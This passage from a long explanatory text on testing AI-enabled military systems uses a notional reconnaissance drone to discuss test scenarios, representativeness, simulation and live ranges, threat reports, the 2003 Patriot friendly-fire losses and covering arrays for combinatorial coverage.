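- The aircraft stays in its permitted airspace and lands without help from the safety pilot.

The radio link returns six minutes after the jamming starts, which leaves the operator four minutes within the time limit to check the pictures and forward the report. The jamming lasts eight minutes, and the aircraft should drift no more than 80 metres in that time. An error of 95 metres would pass, but it would mean that the drift was worse than the engineers had assumed or that something else was adding to the error.

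The testers also need to decide what makes a run void. If fog cuts visibility to 500 metres or the jammer breaks down, the run is void because it did not take place as specified, and the aircraft has not failed it. Under the American instruction, a test that loses required data is incomplete unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation waives the requirement. A single valid pass is weak evidence, because an aircraft that fails half of such runs could easily pass one.

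### Scenarios, test cases and data sets

A scenario describes what happens, and a test case adds what testers need to judge a system by it, including the version under test, the equipment, the measurements and the pass criteria. The night in the valley could be used in one test case on the accuracy of positions and another on the operator's workload, and the same aircraft could pass the first and fail the second.

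A data set is a collection of recorded or artificial inputs, such as 10,000 labelled pictures of vehicles under nets. The recogniser's answer to one picture has no effect on the next. Even a video of the whole run in the valley would be a data set when played back to the aircraft's computer. If the software commanded a second look from the other side of the hedge, the video would still show the original path. Testers can therefore use it to measure recognition, but not to find out whether looking again was a good decision.

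American policy for AI-enabled systems treats these as the same thing. The Department of Defense wants the independent test data, which developers never receive, to be based on existing scenarios, such as those written for defence planning. That can work if someone generates pictures from each scenario, but a plan for a war in a given region does not determine where the hedges are. Two teams could produce very different sets of pictures from the same plan, and the recogniser might do well on only one set.

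### What makes a run realistic

AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)*, a page on an American acquisition reference site, restates the legal requirement to test weapons "under realistic combat conditions". DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, guidance from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, adds that testers should match the expected wartime tempo and test the system from end to end. The aircraft's test scenario therefore puts the operator on a third flight to match that tempo, and continues until the battalion has a report it can use so that the test covers the whole system.

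The manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would in real operations. If units will not have an engineer in the field, no engineer may stand behind the operator during the test and explain what the aircraft is doing.

Friendly units and bystanders matter because, if every vehicle on the range is a target, software that reports anything with wheels or tracks will get a perfect score. Adding two tractors is enough to show that such software can't tell targets from other vehicles. The friendly trucks also test the operator, because the aircraft reports all military vehicles and the operator has to work out whose they are.

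Communications also have to fail realistically. Switching the radio off shows whether the aircraft stores its reports, but real links fade, return for a few seconds and deliver partial messages. The instruction requires testers to examine how such degradation affects the whole mission, including the other systems and units involved.

The opposing side also needs some freedom. In the valley, an officer playing the enemy might be allowed to move the tanks, rearrange the nets and light smoky fires, but not to shoot at the aircraft or jam frequencies that a nearby airport uses. Umpires would enforce these limits. Without this freedom, the tanks would stay by the hedge until the aircraft found them, which few real crews would do after hearing it overhead.

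### Testing to the limits of the mission profile

A test run can be realistic even if its conditions are not typical. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* quotes American guidance to test at least to the limits of the mission profile. In practice, this means scheduling conditions that may be rare in service.

Suppose the profile predicts that satellite navigation will fail for more than five minutes on 3 flights in 100. If the testers plan 40 runs in the same proportions, they will get about one such failure. To learn much about such failures, they have to schedule them far more often than the profile predicts, perhaps in 20 of the 40 runs.

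The raw pass rate then no longer predicts wartime performance. If the aircraft succeeds in 18 of 20 ordinary runs and 10 of 20 with long jamming, it has passed 28 of 40, or 70 per cent. Weighted by the mission profile, its expected success rate is

0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.888,

or about 89 per cent. A staff officer planning for a whole campaign might want that figure. A commander facing an enemy with plenty of jammers should look at the 50 per cent, because the 3 in 100 was only a forecast and the enemy can make it wrong. Testers should report the two groups separately and let readers apply their own weights.

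The guidance suits mechanical parts best. A battery that lasts 90 minutes in severe cold will probably last at least as long on a mild evening, so one run at the limit covers many easier ones. A learned recogniser that works at the limits of the envelope may still fail inside it, so testers need runs there too.

The worst light, the worst visibility, the longest jamming and dirty lenses may coincide so rarely that a commander would learn little from a failure under all of them, and an engineer would struggle to find its cause. It is often more useful to push two or three conditions that affect the same decision, as nets and jamming do. Tests beyond the envelope are also useful. If testers jam satellite navigation for 15 minutes, they already expect an error of about 150 metres and want to learn whether the aircraft warns its operator.

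### Simulation, laboratory and live range

Nobody can afford to fly thousands of runs, so testers divide them among simulation, real hardware in a laboratory and live ranges. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, offer a method from automated driving. They describe each test case and each test setting with the same template, which contains the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) and four added ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

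- how well the setting protects people from hazards
- how complex a test it can handle
- how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings
- how closely the system in the test resembles the real one

A program then compares the two descriptions item by item and rejects any setting that falls short. The ratings below are Skoglund and colleagues' general ones, except the rating for the complexity of simulation, which comes from their case study. They also discuss throughput, which is not one of the four ratings.

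| Setting | Protection from hazards | Complexity | Fidelity of surroundings | Fidelity of system | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | high | high | lower | lower | high |
| Real hardware with simulated surroundings | high | medium | low | high | medium |
| Proving ground | low | limited | high | high | low |

In their case study, a lorry reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. Low sun can dazzle the camera, and they judged that their simulator, CARLA, could not reproduce the glare reliably. They wrote a rule that cuts the simulator's rating for system fidelity from 2 to 1 when the sun is no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular bearing. For a test with low sun, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a rig with a scale-model lorry. This shows that the program applies the rule correctly, but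 the program cannot determine whether the rule puts the boundary in the right place.

The method also handles ranges with both a minimum and a maximum badly, as Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge, because it accepts any number equal to or less than the setting's limit. A climate chamber rated for 40°C would appear suitable for a test at −30°C. The method also leaves out cost and scheduling, which may determine the choice of setting on a military range.

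The night run in the valley needs high fidelity of surroundings, because the result depends on how much heat still comes through a net three hours after the engine stopped. Under the method, that rules out simulation and the laboratory. The run also puts an experimental aircraft over people driving tractors in the dark, so if the safety officer asks for medium protection from hazards, the method rules out the range as well. The testers would then have to change the run. They could drive the tractors by remote control, or fly over real tanks and add the tractors to the aircraft's video electronically, which would lower fidelity only for the tractors.

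Simulations, laboratories and live ranges each leave something untested. Testers can simulate every combination of jamming and radio gap overnight, but a simulation cannot reveal an effect that its builders left out. If they gave every net a uniform temperature, the recogniser may succeed in simulation and fail over a real net with warm patches. In a laboratory, testers can find out whether the real flight computer overheats or responds too slowly, but the camera still looks at an artificial scene and nothing shakes it. A live range has real heat, haze and tired soldiers, but testers can do only a limited number of runs there, cannot choose when there is moonlight and do not face a real enemy. Its few valleys may also look nothing like the ones in the next war.

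American rules limit how far testers can rely on simulation. Before they use simulated results in place of live data in an operational test, they must check the simulation and have it accredited for the part of the operational envelope where they will use it. Accreditation for daylight would not cover cold tanks at night. A good way to check a simulation is to run the same concrete scenario in it and on the range. If the simulated aircraft finds three tanks under nets and the real one finds one, the testers have reason to distrust the other simulated runs with nets.

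Differences between organisations can hinder such comparisons. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different objectives and work at different levels of fidelity, which makes their results hard to combine. A shared concrete scenario would at least have them all testing the same situation.

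### Scripts and free play

Critics object that scripted scenarios reward systems tuned to the script, which can happen even if the developer doesn't cheat. If an aircraft misses the tanks by the hedge, its developer will add pictures of tanks by hedges to the training data, retrain and try again. When the aircraft passes after five rounds, it may have become better at finding hidden tanks or only at searching hedges. The test results cannot show which, because the tanks in the script are always by a hedge.

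Withholding some scenarios from developers helps prevent them from tuning a system to its tests. The manual on AI-enabled systems requires each programme to appoint a trusted agent, who works with the test agencies to maintain test data and keep some of it back for independent tests. But once the developer learns why an aircraft failed a withheld scenario, the next version may be tuned to that scenario too, so testers need a steady supply of new ones. Existing planning scenarios may be a poor source, since some contractors will already know them.

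In free play, an opponent makes choices during the test. An officer who notices that the aircraft always checks hedges will hide the tanks in a barnyard, which the scriptwriter may not have considered. This is closer to war than any script, but it makes software versions harder to compare. If the old version faced tanks in a wood and the new one faced tanks in a meadow, the new version's better result may only reflect the easier hiding place. Testers can record the opponent's moves and replay them in simulation to make the comparison fair, but the recorded opponent no longer reacts to what the aircraft does. Free play may also miss the condition that testers most need to see, because the opponent may never switch on the jammer.

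It also fits awkwardly with American procedure. Once a test has begun, changes to an approved plan require consultation and sometimes the Director's agreement, so the opponent's range of choices has to be approved in advance as part of the plan. AcqNotes adds that tests should use only validated, accredited representations of threats unless the Director's office has been consulted. An officer's improvised use of wet straw and a bonfire may not qualify, although a real enemy might well do the same.

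The objection is a good reason not to rely on scripts alone, but scripts are still useful. Testers need repeatable runs to tell whether a software change helped, and a developer who knows the script can still fail it. A sensible programme would keep some scripted runs for comparing versions, withhold others from developers, and add free play once the aircraft can pass both. When the opponent finds a trick that works, such as the barnyard, testers can record it as a new concrete scenario and repeat it.

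## Making scenarios represent a future war

In the valley run, the testers gave the enemy camouflage nets and a jammer that blocked satellite navigation for eight minutes. A real enemy may have better nets, or may not use jamming. Testers base the war on planning scenarios, the enemy's equipment on intelligence reports, and some of the enemy's ideas on wargames. Then they look for substitutes for the range that behave like the real equipment.

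### Planning scenarios

A defence planning scenario describes a possible war at the level of governments and whole armed forces, including who fights whom, with what aims and under what restrictions. The Pentagon uses such scenarios mainly to decide how large its forces should be and what to buy. Under the Department of Defense directive *Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA)* (2011), the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy approves the scenarios, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approves the concepts of operation and accompanying forces. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment approves the baselines, which are agreed data sets that later studies start from.

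The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the intelligence in these scenarios. Under the directive, this means that the agency approves the assumptions as plausible, but does not assess whether the events are likely. Readers of a test report that describes a scenario as validated could easily mistake the scenario for a forecast.

For the notional reconnaissance aircraft, a planning scenario would supply a region, a season and an opposing army. Testers could then look up the region's terrain and climate. American testers of AI-enabled systems must use existing scenarios of this kind for their independent test data, so the quality of those scenarios directly affects the tests.

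The directive calls for scenarios from the near to the long term but sets no dates. Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, doubt that any planning process can identify which scenarios will place the heaviest demands on the force in 10 or 20 years. They studied unclassified documents and talked to current and former participants. The process lets senior leaders try proposed forces against detailed contingencies, so they did not consider it broken, but they found that it adapted slowly when conditions changed, as happened in Europe, and tended to settle on a single approved version of each war. They recommended a small team that would constantly produce rough new scenarios and offer the best ones for full study. Testers could also use the rejected scenarios, because one that is too unlikely to justify adding a division may still expose a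 fault in a drone.

### Threat reports, wargames and stand-ins

American programmes base the enemy equipment in their scenarios on a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which assesses the threats to one system. Under the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), programme staff, testers and intelligence analysts first agree on the system's critical functions and the relevant threats. A specialised intelligence centre then writes the report. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates the reports for certain major programmes and the armed services validate the rest.

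The programme's test plan draws on this report. If the report lists a jammer of a given power among enemy brigades' equipment, testers can work out how long the aircraft would lose satellite navigation on a typical flight and use the estimate to set the levels of that factor. According to AcqNotes' *Intelligence & Security*, the report's forecast extends to initial operational capability, roughly the date when the first unit can use the system. If a drone stays in service for ten years after that, the forecast will not cover those years unless somebody keeps the report up to date.

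Analysts can also set critical intelligence parameters, which are levels of enemy capability at which the system's mission may fail. Intelligence centres monitor whether an enemy has reached them. The notional aircraft tolerates ten minutes without satellite navigation, so one parameter would be a jammer that can block the signal for longer than that and survive. If a centre reported such a jammer, programme staff would know that the envelope no longer covers the threat. This method works well for capabilities that people can name and count, but it would not work for something intelligence officers have never seen, such as a new way of hiding a tank.

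The Department of Defense requires Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) reports for its major acquisitions and for systems overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Programmes on faster purchasing routes can request one, but the intelligence centres may lack the capacity to write it. The programme's own analysts may then compile an unvalidated report, which is often better than nothing, according to the guidebook. The scenarios for a cheap drone bought quickly may therefore rest on weaker intelligence than those for a destroyer, even though the tactics used against drones probably change faster.

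Wargames, in which people play the opposing commanders, can suggest what the enemy might do with the equipment in the report. Suppose the officer playing the enemy knows that a drone searches the valley every night. She keeps her tanks in separate villages and brings them together only twenty minutes before the attack. Until then, the drone correctly reports that no tanks are gathering, so the battalion gets its warning too late. Because the drone's recogniser makes no mistake, testers who only parked tanks in groups would have missed this problem.

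The 2011 directive doesn't name anyone to approve wargames, and organisers can set a game in any year. An idea from a game becomes a test condition when somebody writes it into a scenario or a test plan, both of which need approval. The game doesn't show how likely the idea is to occur in war. Because one player once scattered her tanks, testers know that an enemy could do this, but they don't know how often real commanders would.

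Testers need stand-ins for the enemy's equipment, such as target vehicles, transmitters that imitate foreign jammers, or computer models. Since 2000, a joint office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and the Defense Intelligence Agency has helped testers obtain these stand-ins and has led their validation and certification, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*. This includes assessing how far each stand-in may differ from the weapon troops would meet in combat. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office worked on 14 validation efforts and completed more than 70 threat models, over 50 of which were closed-loop, meaning they respond to what the system under test does. For planned tests of the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, specialists identified a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade lidar, a sensor that measures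 distance with pulses of light.

Testers should approve a stand-in only for the characteristics that have been compared with the real thing. An old tank hull may look right on a daylight camera, but without a working engine it cannot reproduce the heat of a tank that stopped an hour ago. DOT&E lists unmanned systems and electromagnetic warfare among the areas where American test capabilities still have gaps.

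### What representativeness means

Representativeness is the degree to which test conditions resemble those of intended use in the ways that affect performance. A range in Nevada might represent a Polish valley well enough to test an aircraft's battery but not its recogniser, which may respond to the colour of the ground. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a learned component's performance, so testers may match the two places on everything they consider important and still miss one.

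A test can be realistic, with tired operators and an inventive opponent, and still not represent the future war. For example, the test may take place on farmland and the war in towns. High coverage does not guarantee representativeness either. Testers could try every combination of conditions in the envelope once, but almost all of the fighting might happen under just three of them.

If testers knew how often each condition would occur in the war, they could measure the mismatch. Let tᵢ be the share of test runs in condition i and uᵢ the share of wartime flights in it. A standard measure, the total variation distance, is

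d = ½ × Σ |tᵢ − uᵢ|

The measure d is half the sum of the absolute differences between each condition's share of the test and its share of the war. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the test and the war have no condition in common. Suppose the shares for farmland, woodland and towns are 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the test and 20, 30 and 50 per cent in the war. Then d is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), or 0.3. If the aircraft performs equally well over each kind of ground in the test and the war, its average success rate in the war can differ from the test result by at most 30 percentage points. With success rates of 95 per cent over farmland, 80 over woodland and 60 over towns, the average would be 83.5 per cent in the test and 73 per cent in the war.

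So a measure of representativeness would be valuable, because it would limit how wrong a test result could be as a prediction. The Department of Defense manual suggests a comparison with the operational environment, which needs both sets of shares. Testers can calculate tᵢ from their own records, but to calculate uᵢ they need records of a war that has not taken place.

### The argument that nobody can measure it

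A general argument against measuring representativeness is that testers have no sample of the future engagement to compare with their test. A test should resemble the engagement in which the system will be used, but that engagement has not happened, and the opponent will adapt before and during it, partly in response to the system.

Testers who want to predict a success rate need a test that resembles the engagement, or at least weights to correct for the differences. Tests can reveal faults without this resemblance. If the aircraft reports a haystack as a tank on a sunny afternoon with no enemy present, the fault is real. Such tests can also reveal simple physical limits. A battery that runs out after 40 minutes in a climate chamber will not last 90 minutes in a cold valley.

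Testers can estimate some conditions of a future engagement from past records, because terrain, climate and physics change slowly or not at all. If a planning scenario names a region, they can consult decades of weather records for it. These records are a good basis for the environmental part of the envelope if the scenario has the right region. They are less useful for combinations of weather and enemy action, because the enemy can choose when to attack. Fog may cover a valley on one morning in ten, but an enemy worried about drones can wait for it. In December 1944 the German army chose a period of bad flying weather for its offensive in the Ardennes. Testers using the climate record would have estimated the overall frequency of fog correctly but underestimated its frequency during attacks.

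Past wars also provide partial samples, although the value of combat data as evidence depends on how people collected it. The record of Patriot, an American missile-defence system, shows how a past war can mislead. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had great trouble intercepting Iraqi Scud missiles, which tended to break up in flight. A tester who used 1991 as a sample would have prepared for more Scuds. When the United States fought Iraq again in 2003, Patriot met none, according to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), which summarises an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information. It faced slower ballistic missiles that were easier to shoot down, and low-flying cruise missiles that it could not handle.

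The enemy will adapt, but adapting takes time and resources. The enemy cannot replace its tanks in a month or change the weather, and it has to find out what the new system does before it can respond. The first weeks of use may therefore resemble the threat report more closely than later months do. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for continuous testing and threat assessment. This would help testers keep up with the enemy's changes, but not predict them.

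Enemy adaptation to the system itself is harder to deal with, because a good test result can make the test less representative. If the aircraft reliably finds tanks under nets, the enemy will eventually stop relying on nets, and the successful runs will represent a situation that has become rare. A lower success rate after that need not mean the aircraft has failed. An enemy who has to scatter tanks across six villages to avoid it will attack more slowly, and the battalion may consider that worth the price of a cheap drone.

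No single figure can therefore show how well a test represents a coming war. Testers can still compare individual parts of the test with named references, such as visibility with thirty years of March weather, the jammers with the threat report, and the operators' workload with recent exercises. For the enemy's tactics, they would have to write "no reference available". That list would be more useful to a commander than one overall score, which would have to include an unstated guess about those tactics.

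### Many futures instead of one forecast

Another approach is to test the system against many different futures and look for a design that performs acceptably in most of them. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have developed methods for this. Davis (2012), a review of that work, uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know with confidence which model describes the problem, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. A future war clearly fits this definition. Davis recommends varying all the assumptions together instead of one at a time, and often giving no special weight to a baseline case.

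One such method is robust decision making. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, presents it as a way to use computers to make better decisions without better predictions. In the four steps set out in RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, analysts frame the decision, generate hundreds or thousands of cases, find the cases in which a plan fails and weigh the trade-offs between plans. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method, as a proof of concept, to the mix of air-launched weapons that the United States should buy. The researchers ran a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generated many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of campaigns, and used the combination to stress-test alternative mixes.

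Testers might use the method to compare two versions of the notional aircraft. Version A has trained mostly on farmland. Version B has trained on more varied ground and carries an extra navigation camera, whose weight shortens its flights. The success rates are invented.

| Future | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, little jamming (the forecast) | 95% | 85% |
| Towns, little jamming | 50% | 75% |
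| Farmland, heavy jamming | 40% | 70% |
| Towns, heavy jamming | 30% | 65% |

A test based on the forecast alone would favour A. Averaged over the other three futures, A succeeds 40 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. If q is the probability that the forecast is right, and the other three futures are equally likely, A is the better choice only when

0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) > 0.85q + 0.70(1 − q),

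which means that q must exceed 75 per cent. Nobody knows q, but a general may be quite sure that it is below 75 per cent, and that is enough to choose B.

This does not refute the argument against measuring representativeness. The table helps the general choose between two aircraft, but it doesn't predict how either will perform in the war. That may be enough for a purchase. The table is much less help to a company commander who has to decide tonight whether to trust a report that a valley is empty, because the commander needs to know how often such reports are wrong.

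Testing against many futures also requires many runs. Lempert and colleagues could generate thousands of campaigns because their model ran fast, whereas testers on a range might manage 40 flights. If they divide those flights equally among four futures, a measured success rate of 70 per cent in one future has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If they fly all 40 in a single future, the standard error is about 7 points. Testers would do better to explore widely in simulation and use the flights for a few well-chosen futures.

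Davis has a procedure for choosing scenarios. Analysts first explore the whole range of possibilities, then pick a small "spanning set" of scenarios such that a force able to handle all of them will probably handle whatever happens. In a study of rapid long-range conventional strikes, analysts identified three kinds of scenario through imaginative analysis, history and games with human players. The scenarios tested how fast the force could respond, how well its reconnaissance could find mobile targets and whether it could destroy hard, buried facilities. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* acknowledges a complaint about ordinary scenario planning, that a small number of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. Davis's procedure answers this by giving a reason for the choice, although the choice still depends on somebody's judgment.

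A spanning set gives less assurance about a learned component than about a force, because a recogniser that works over farmland and over towns may still fail over the villages in between. The procedure also depends on what its designers include, so a situation nobody foresaw will be missing from every future, even if there are ten thousand.

There is also pressure to leave out awkward futures. A programme manager whose aircraft performs well over farmland, for example, has little reason to ask for scenarios set in towns. Davis warns analysts not to narrow the range of futures to fit conventional wisdom or avoid controversy, and has found that clients' representatives sometimes resist going beyond the standard cases.

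### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British one. Patriot's automation long predates modern machine learning, but the case is useful because the Defense Science Board (2005) investigated it, published figures and distinguished several causes.

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air with radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In 2003 its task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The coalition deployed about 60 firing units, which engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called the missile defence a substantial success overall.

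In two other incidents, Patriots fired at coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, since people might not have time to check each target. But Patriot was used in a very different war, with nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The Board rounded this to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. The full report is classified and the public summary does not describe Patriot's earlier tests, so the comparison here is with the war the design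 suited, not with those tests. The Arms Control Association quotes a similar criticism, that Patriot needed more mobility because American forces had moved from defending Cold War Europe to taking the offensive.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose, with invented error rates, that the software recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 900 missiles and 900 friendly flights, it would raise about 891 correct alarms and probably no false ones. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the same software would raise about 9 correct alarms and 4 false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be for friendly aircraft, and an operator who had learned to trust the alarms in the earlier war would be a danger to those aircraft.

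This part of the failure was a scenario error. The Board judged the procedures, displays and software a poor match for the conditions. A test with the right ratio of friendly aircraft to threats might have exposed the problem. No test range could fly 41,000 aircraft, so testers would have had to feed simulated friendly traffic to a real battery and its crew.

Training exercises, by contrast, had already exposed the failure of identification. Friendly aircraft carried a device known as Mode IV, which answers a coded radio challenge so that batteries will not shoot. It had performed very poorly in many exercises, as it did in the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. The exercises had represented the war well enough. The responsible officials needed to act on the results they already had, and a more realistic scenario would probably have produced another bad one.

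Poor communications fall somewhere between the two. The Board found that air-defence systems had neither the links to share their data routinely nor the means to match one radar's tracks with another's, so a battery could be very much alone. Yet people tended to assume that such sharing was routine. A test scenario could have revealed the problem by giving the crew only the links it would have in the field, instead of perfect ones.

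Training is the hardest cause to isolate, because the operators may have done what their instructors taught them. If the Army trained them for heavy missile attacks, their trust in the software followed from the choice of scenario. The Board wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But if Iraq had fired missiles by the dozen, crews who stopped to check every target might have let some through. The Board expected future wars to involve missile defence and air defence at the same time, so crews need practice in both trusting the automation and overruling it.

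None of this fully explains either shooting. The Defense Science Board described complex chains of events and often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It estimated that, with so many aircraft and batteries, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be fatal.

The 41,000 flights were the coalition's own, so its planners did not need to predict anything about Iraq to know that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft. The difficulty of predicting an adaptive enemy therefore does not excuse the scenario error. Scenario writers should check that they have represented their own side correctly before they consider what the enemy will do.

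### When users change the mission

Even a perfect forecast of the enemy would not be enough, because a system's users also change how they use it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 bomb, which was intended for buildings but which crews came to use against moving vehicles. A test against buildings would have represented the intended use accurately, but crews would have learned very little from it about hitting moving vehicles.

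The crews could switch to attacking moving lorries because the bomb steers towards a laser spot and people controlled the laser. They could keep the spot on a lorry, judge how far the lorry would travel while the bomb fell, and abandon the attack if it drove under a bridge. An autonomous bomb that had learned to recognise buildings would need new training before it could attack lorries, and its earlier test results would not apply to the retrained version.

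A new use can invalidate earlier test results even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose soldiers start using the notional aircraft to direct artillery. The valley, tanks and jamming are the same, but the gunners need positions accurate to within 20 metres, whereas the battalion staff needed 100. At a drift of 10 metres a minute, the aircraft can now meet the requirement without satellite navigation for only two minutes instead of ten. Most of the runs it passed under long jamming would fail the new requirement.

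The Department of Defense warns that commanders may use an autonomous system for a new task it can't do, or refuse to use it for one it could do well. Excessive or outdated testing can also delay a useful adaptation. If testers record the position error in every run instead of only "pass" or "fail", they can check the old results against the gunners' requirement in an afternoon and fly new runs only where the old results leave doubt. Before the first flight, they can also ask experienced soldiers what else they would try to do with the aircraft, including uses that seem like bad ideas, because soldiers may well try those too.

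## Measuring how much of the envelope has been tested

Even with well-chosen scenarios, testers will run only a small part of what the envelope allows, and commanders will want to know how much they have tested. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include. A figure of 80 per cent coverage means little unless the testers also state which set they used.

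Software engineers use a similar term, code coverage, for how much of a program's source code runs during a test. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that this figure does not necessarily show whether the whole system has been tested adequately. It is especially uninformative for a learned recogniser, which runs much the same code for every picture, so one photograph of an empty field could give nearly complete code coverage.

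### Counting the combinations

The notional reconnaissance aircraft has eight factors with four levels each, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536, full combinations. Testers can make the problem smaller by counting pairs of levels, such as "dark night" with "town". There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight factors, and each choice allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so there are 28 × 16 = 448 pairs. The same calculation gives 56 × 64 = 3,584 triples.

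A single run covers many of these at once. Because it fixes a level for every factor, it includes 28 pairs and 56 triples.

The designers' exclusions, such as trees on bare earth, remove five of the pairs. That leaves 443 pairs, 3,464 triples and 46,800 full combinations. Testers should divide by these smaller numbers, but the round figures below ignore the exclusions to keep the arithmetic simple.

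Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the general formula. Let U be the set of valid full combinations and D the set of test runs. Write Uₜ and Dₜ for the combinations of t levels that appear in each. The t-way coverage of D is

Cₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". If the test flights include 310 of the 443 valid pairs, their two-way coverage is 310/443, or about 70 per cent.

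### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination of t levels at least once. For pairs, the list needs at least 16 runs, because any two factors have 16 pairs of levels between them and each run includes only one of them. This table shows how to fit a third factor into the same 16 runs, with one run per cell.

| Visibility | Daylight | Twilight | Moonlit night | Dark night |
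|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10 km | bare earth | grass or crops | woodland | town |
| 5–10 km | grass or crops | bare earth | town | woodland |
| 2–5 km | woodland | town | bare earth | grass or crops |
| 1–2 km | town | woodland | grass or crops | bare earth |

In this table, called a Latin square, each kind of ground appears once in every row and once in every column, so it is paired with every visibility and every kind of light. A second square can assign a vehicle movement to each run so that every movement is also paired with every kind of ground, and a third can assign the concealment. With four levels, at most three squares can be compatible with one another. The construction therefore handles up to five factors in 16 runs, as *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes.

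The aircraft has eight factors, so it needs more runs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) gives the minimum as 19 runs for six four-level factors and 21 for seven. Eight factors cannot need fewer runs than seven, so the aircraft needs at least 21. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) reports a 24-run array for twelve four-level factors, found by computer search. Testers can delete four of its columns to get an array for eight factors, so 24 runs are enough. A programme that flies 24 is therefore at most three over the minimum.

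Such uncertainty is normal, since the smallest possible sizes of these arrays are generally unknown, according to NIST, the American standards institute. For years testers looked up the best known sizes in Charles Colbourn's online tables, but these went offline in 2025 after he retired and his university redesigned its website. Copies survive in an internet archive, and Grömping has written free software that builds many of the arrays.

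Twenty-four flights would fit into a live test of 40. The more obvious plan, changing one factor at a time from an easy baseline, takes 25 runs, one for the baseline and one for each of the 24 other levels, and includes only 196 of the 448 pairs, or 44 per cent. It would never combine a dark night with a town unless one of them was in the baseline.

The 24 runs cover every pair but miss most larger combinations. They include at most 24 × 56 = 1,344 triples, or 37.5 per cent of the total, and 0.04 per cent of the full combinations. A programme office could truthfully quote any of these figures as its coverage. Covering every triple would take at least 64 runs.

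Exclusions make a ready-made array harder to use. If one of its runs puts trees on bare earth, the testers cannot fly it, but deleting it may leave as many as 27 other pairs untested. They can cover those pairs by replacing the run with two, one that keeps the bare earth and one that keeps the trees, but this adds a flight.

When a run fails, the cause may be a single factor, any of the run's 28 pairs, or a larger combination. Testers can repeat the run, changing one factor each time, to see which change makes the failure go away. This works well when the failure recurs every time, but badly when it occurs on one flight in three.

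### Evidence for testing small combinations

Testers settle for covering pairs and triples of factors because of a finding about ordinary software. Cody and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo as evidence that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) attributes most software faults to interactions of two, three or four factors, while *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) goes up to six. The higher limit requires many more runs, at least 4,096 to cover every six-way combination of four-level factors.

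The finding makes sense for hand-written code. A programmer may make a mistake in a rule that stores the report when the satellite signal is lost and the radio is silent. Any run with both conditions will then expose the mistake, whatever the light or the ground. Programmers seldom write rules with seven conditions, so few faults need seven factors to appear.

A learned recogniser has no such rules. Its answer depends on many features of the picture at once, and a study of faults in written programs gives little reason to expect its errors to involve no more than two conditions at a time. Cody and colleagues add that a learned component's faults may not recur, so trying each combination once may be inadequate. On this evidence, a covering array is a well-founded way to test the aircraft's navigation and radio software. It is also a sensible way to spread out the recogniser's test runs, but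 passing them all justifies much less confidence in the recogniser than in the other software.

### Comparing two sets of data

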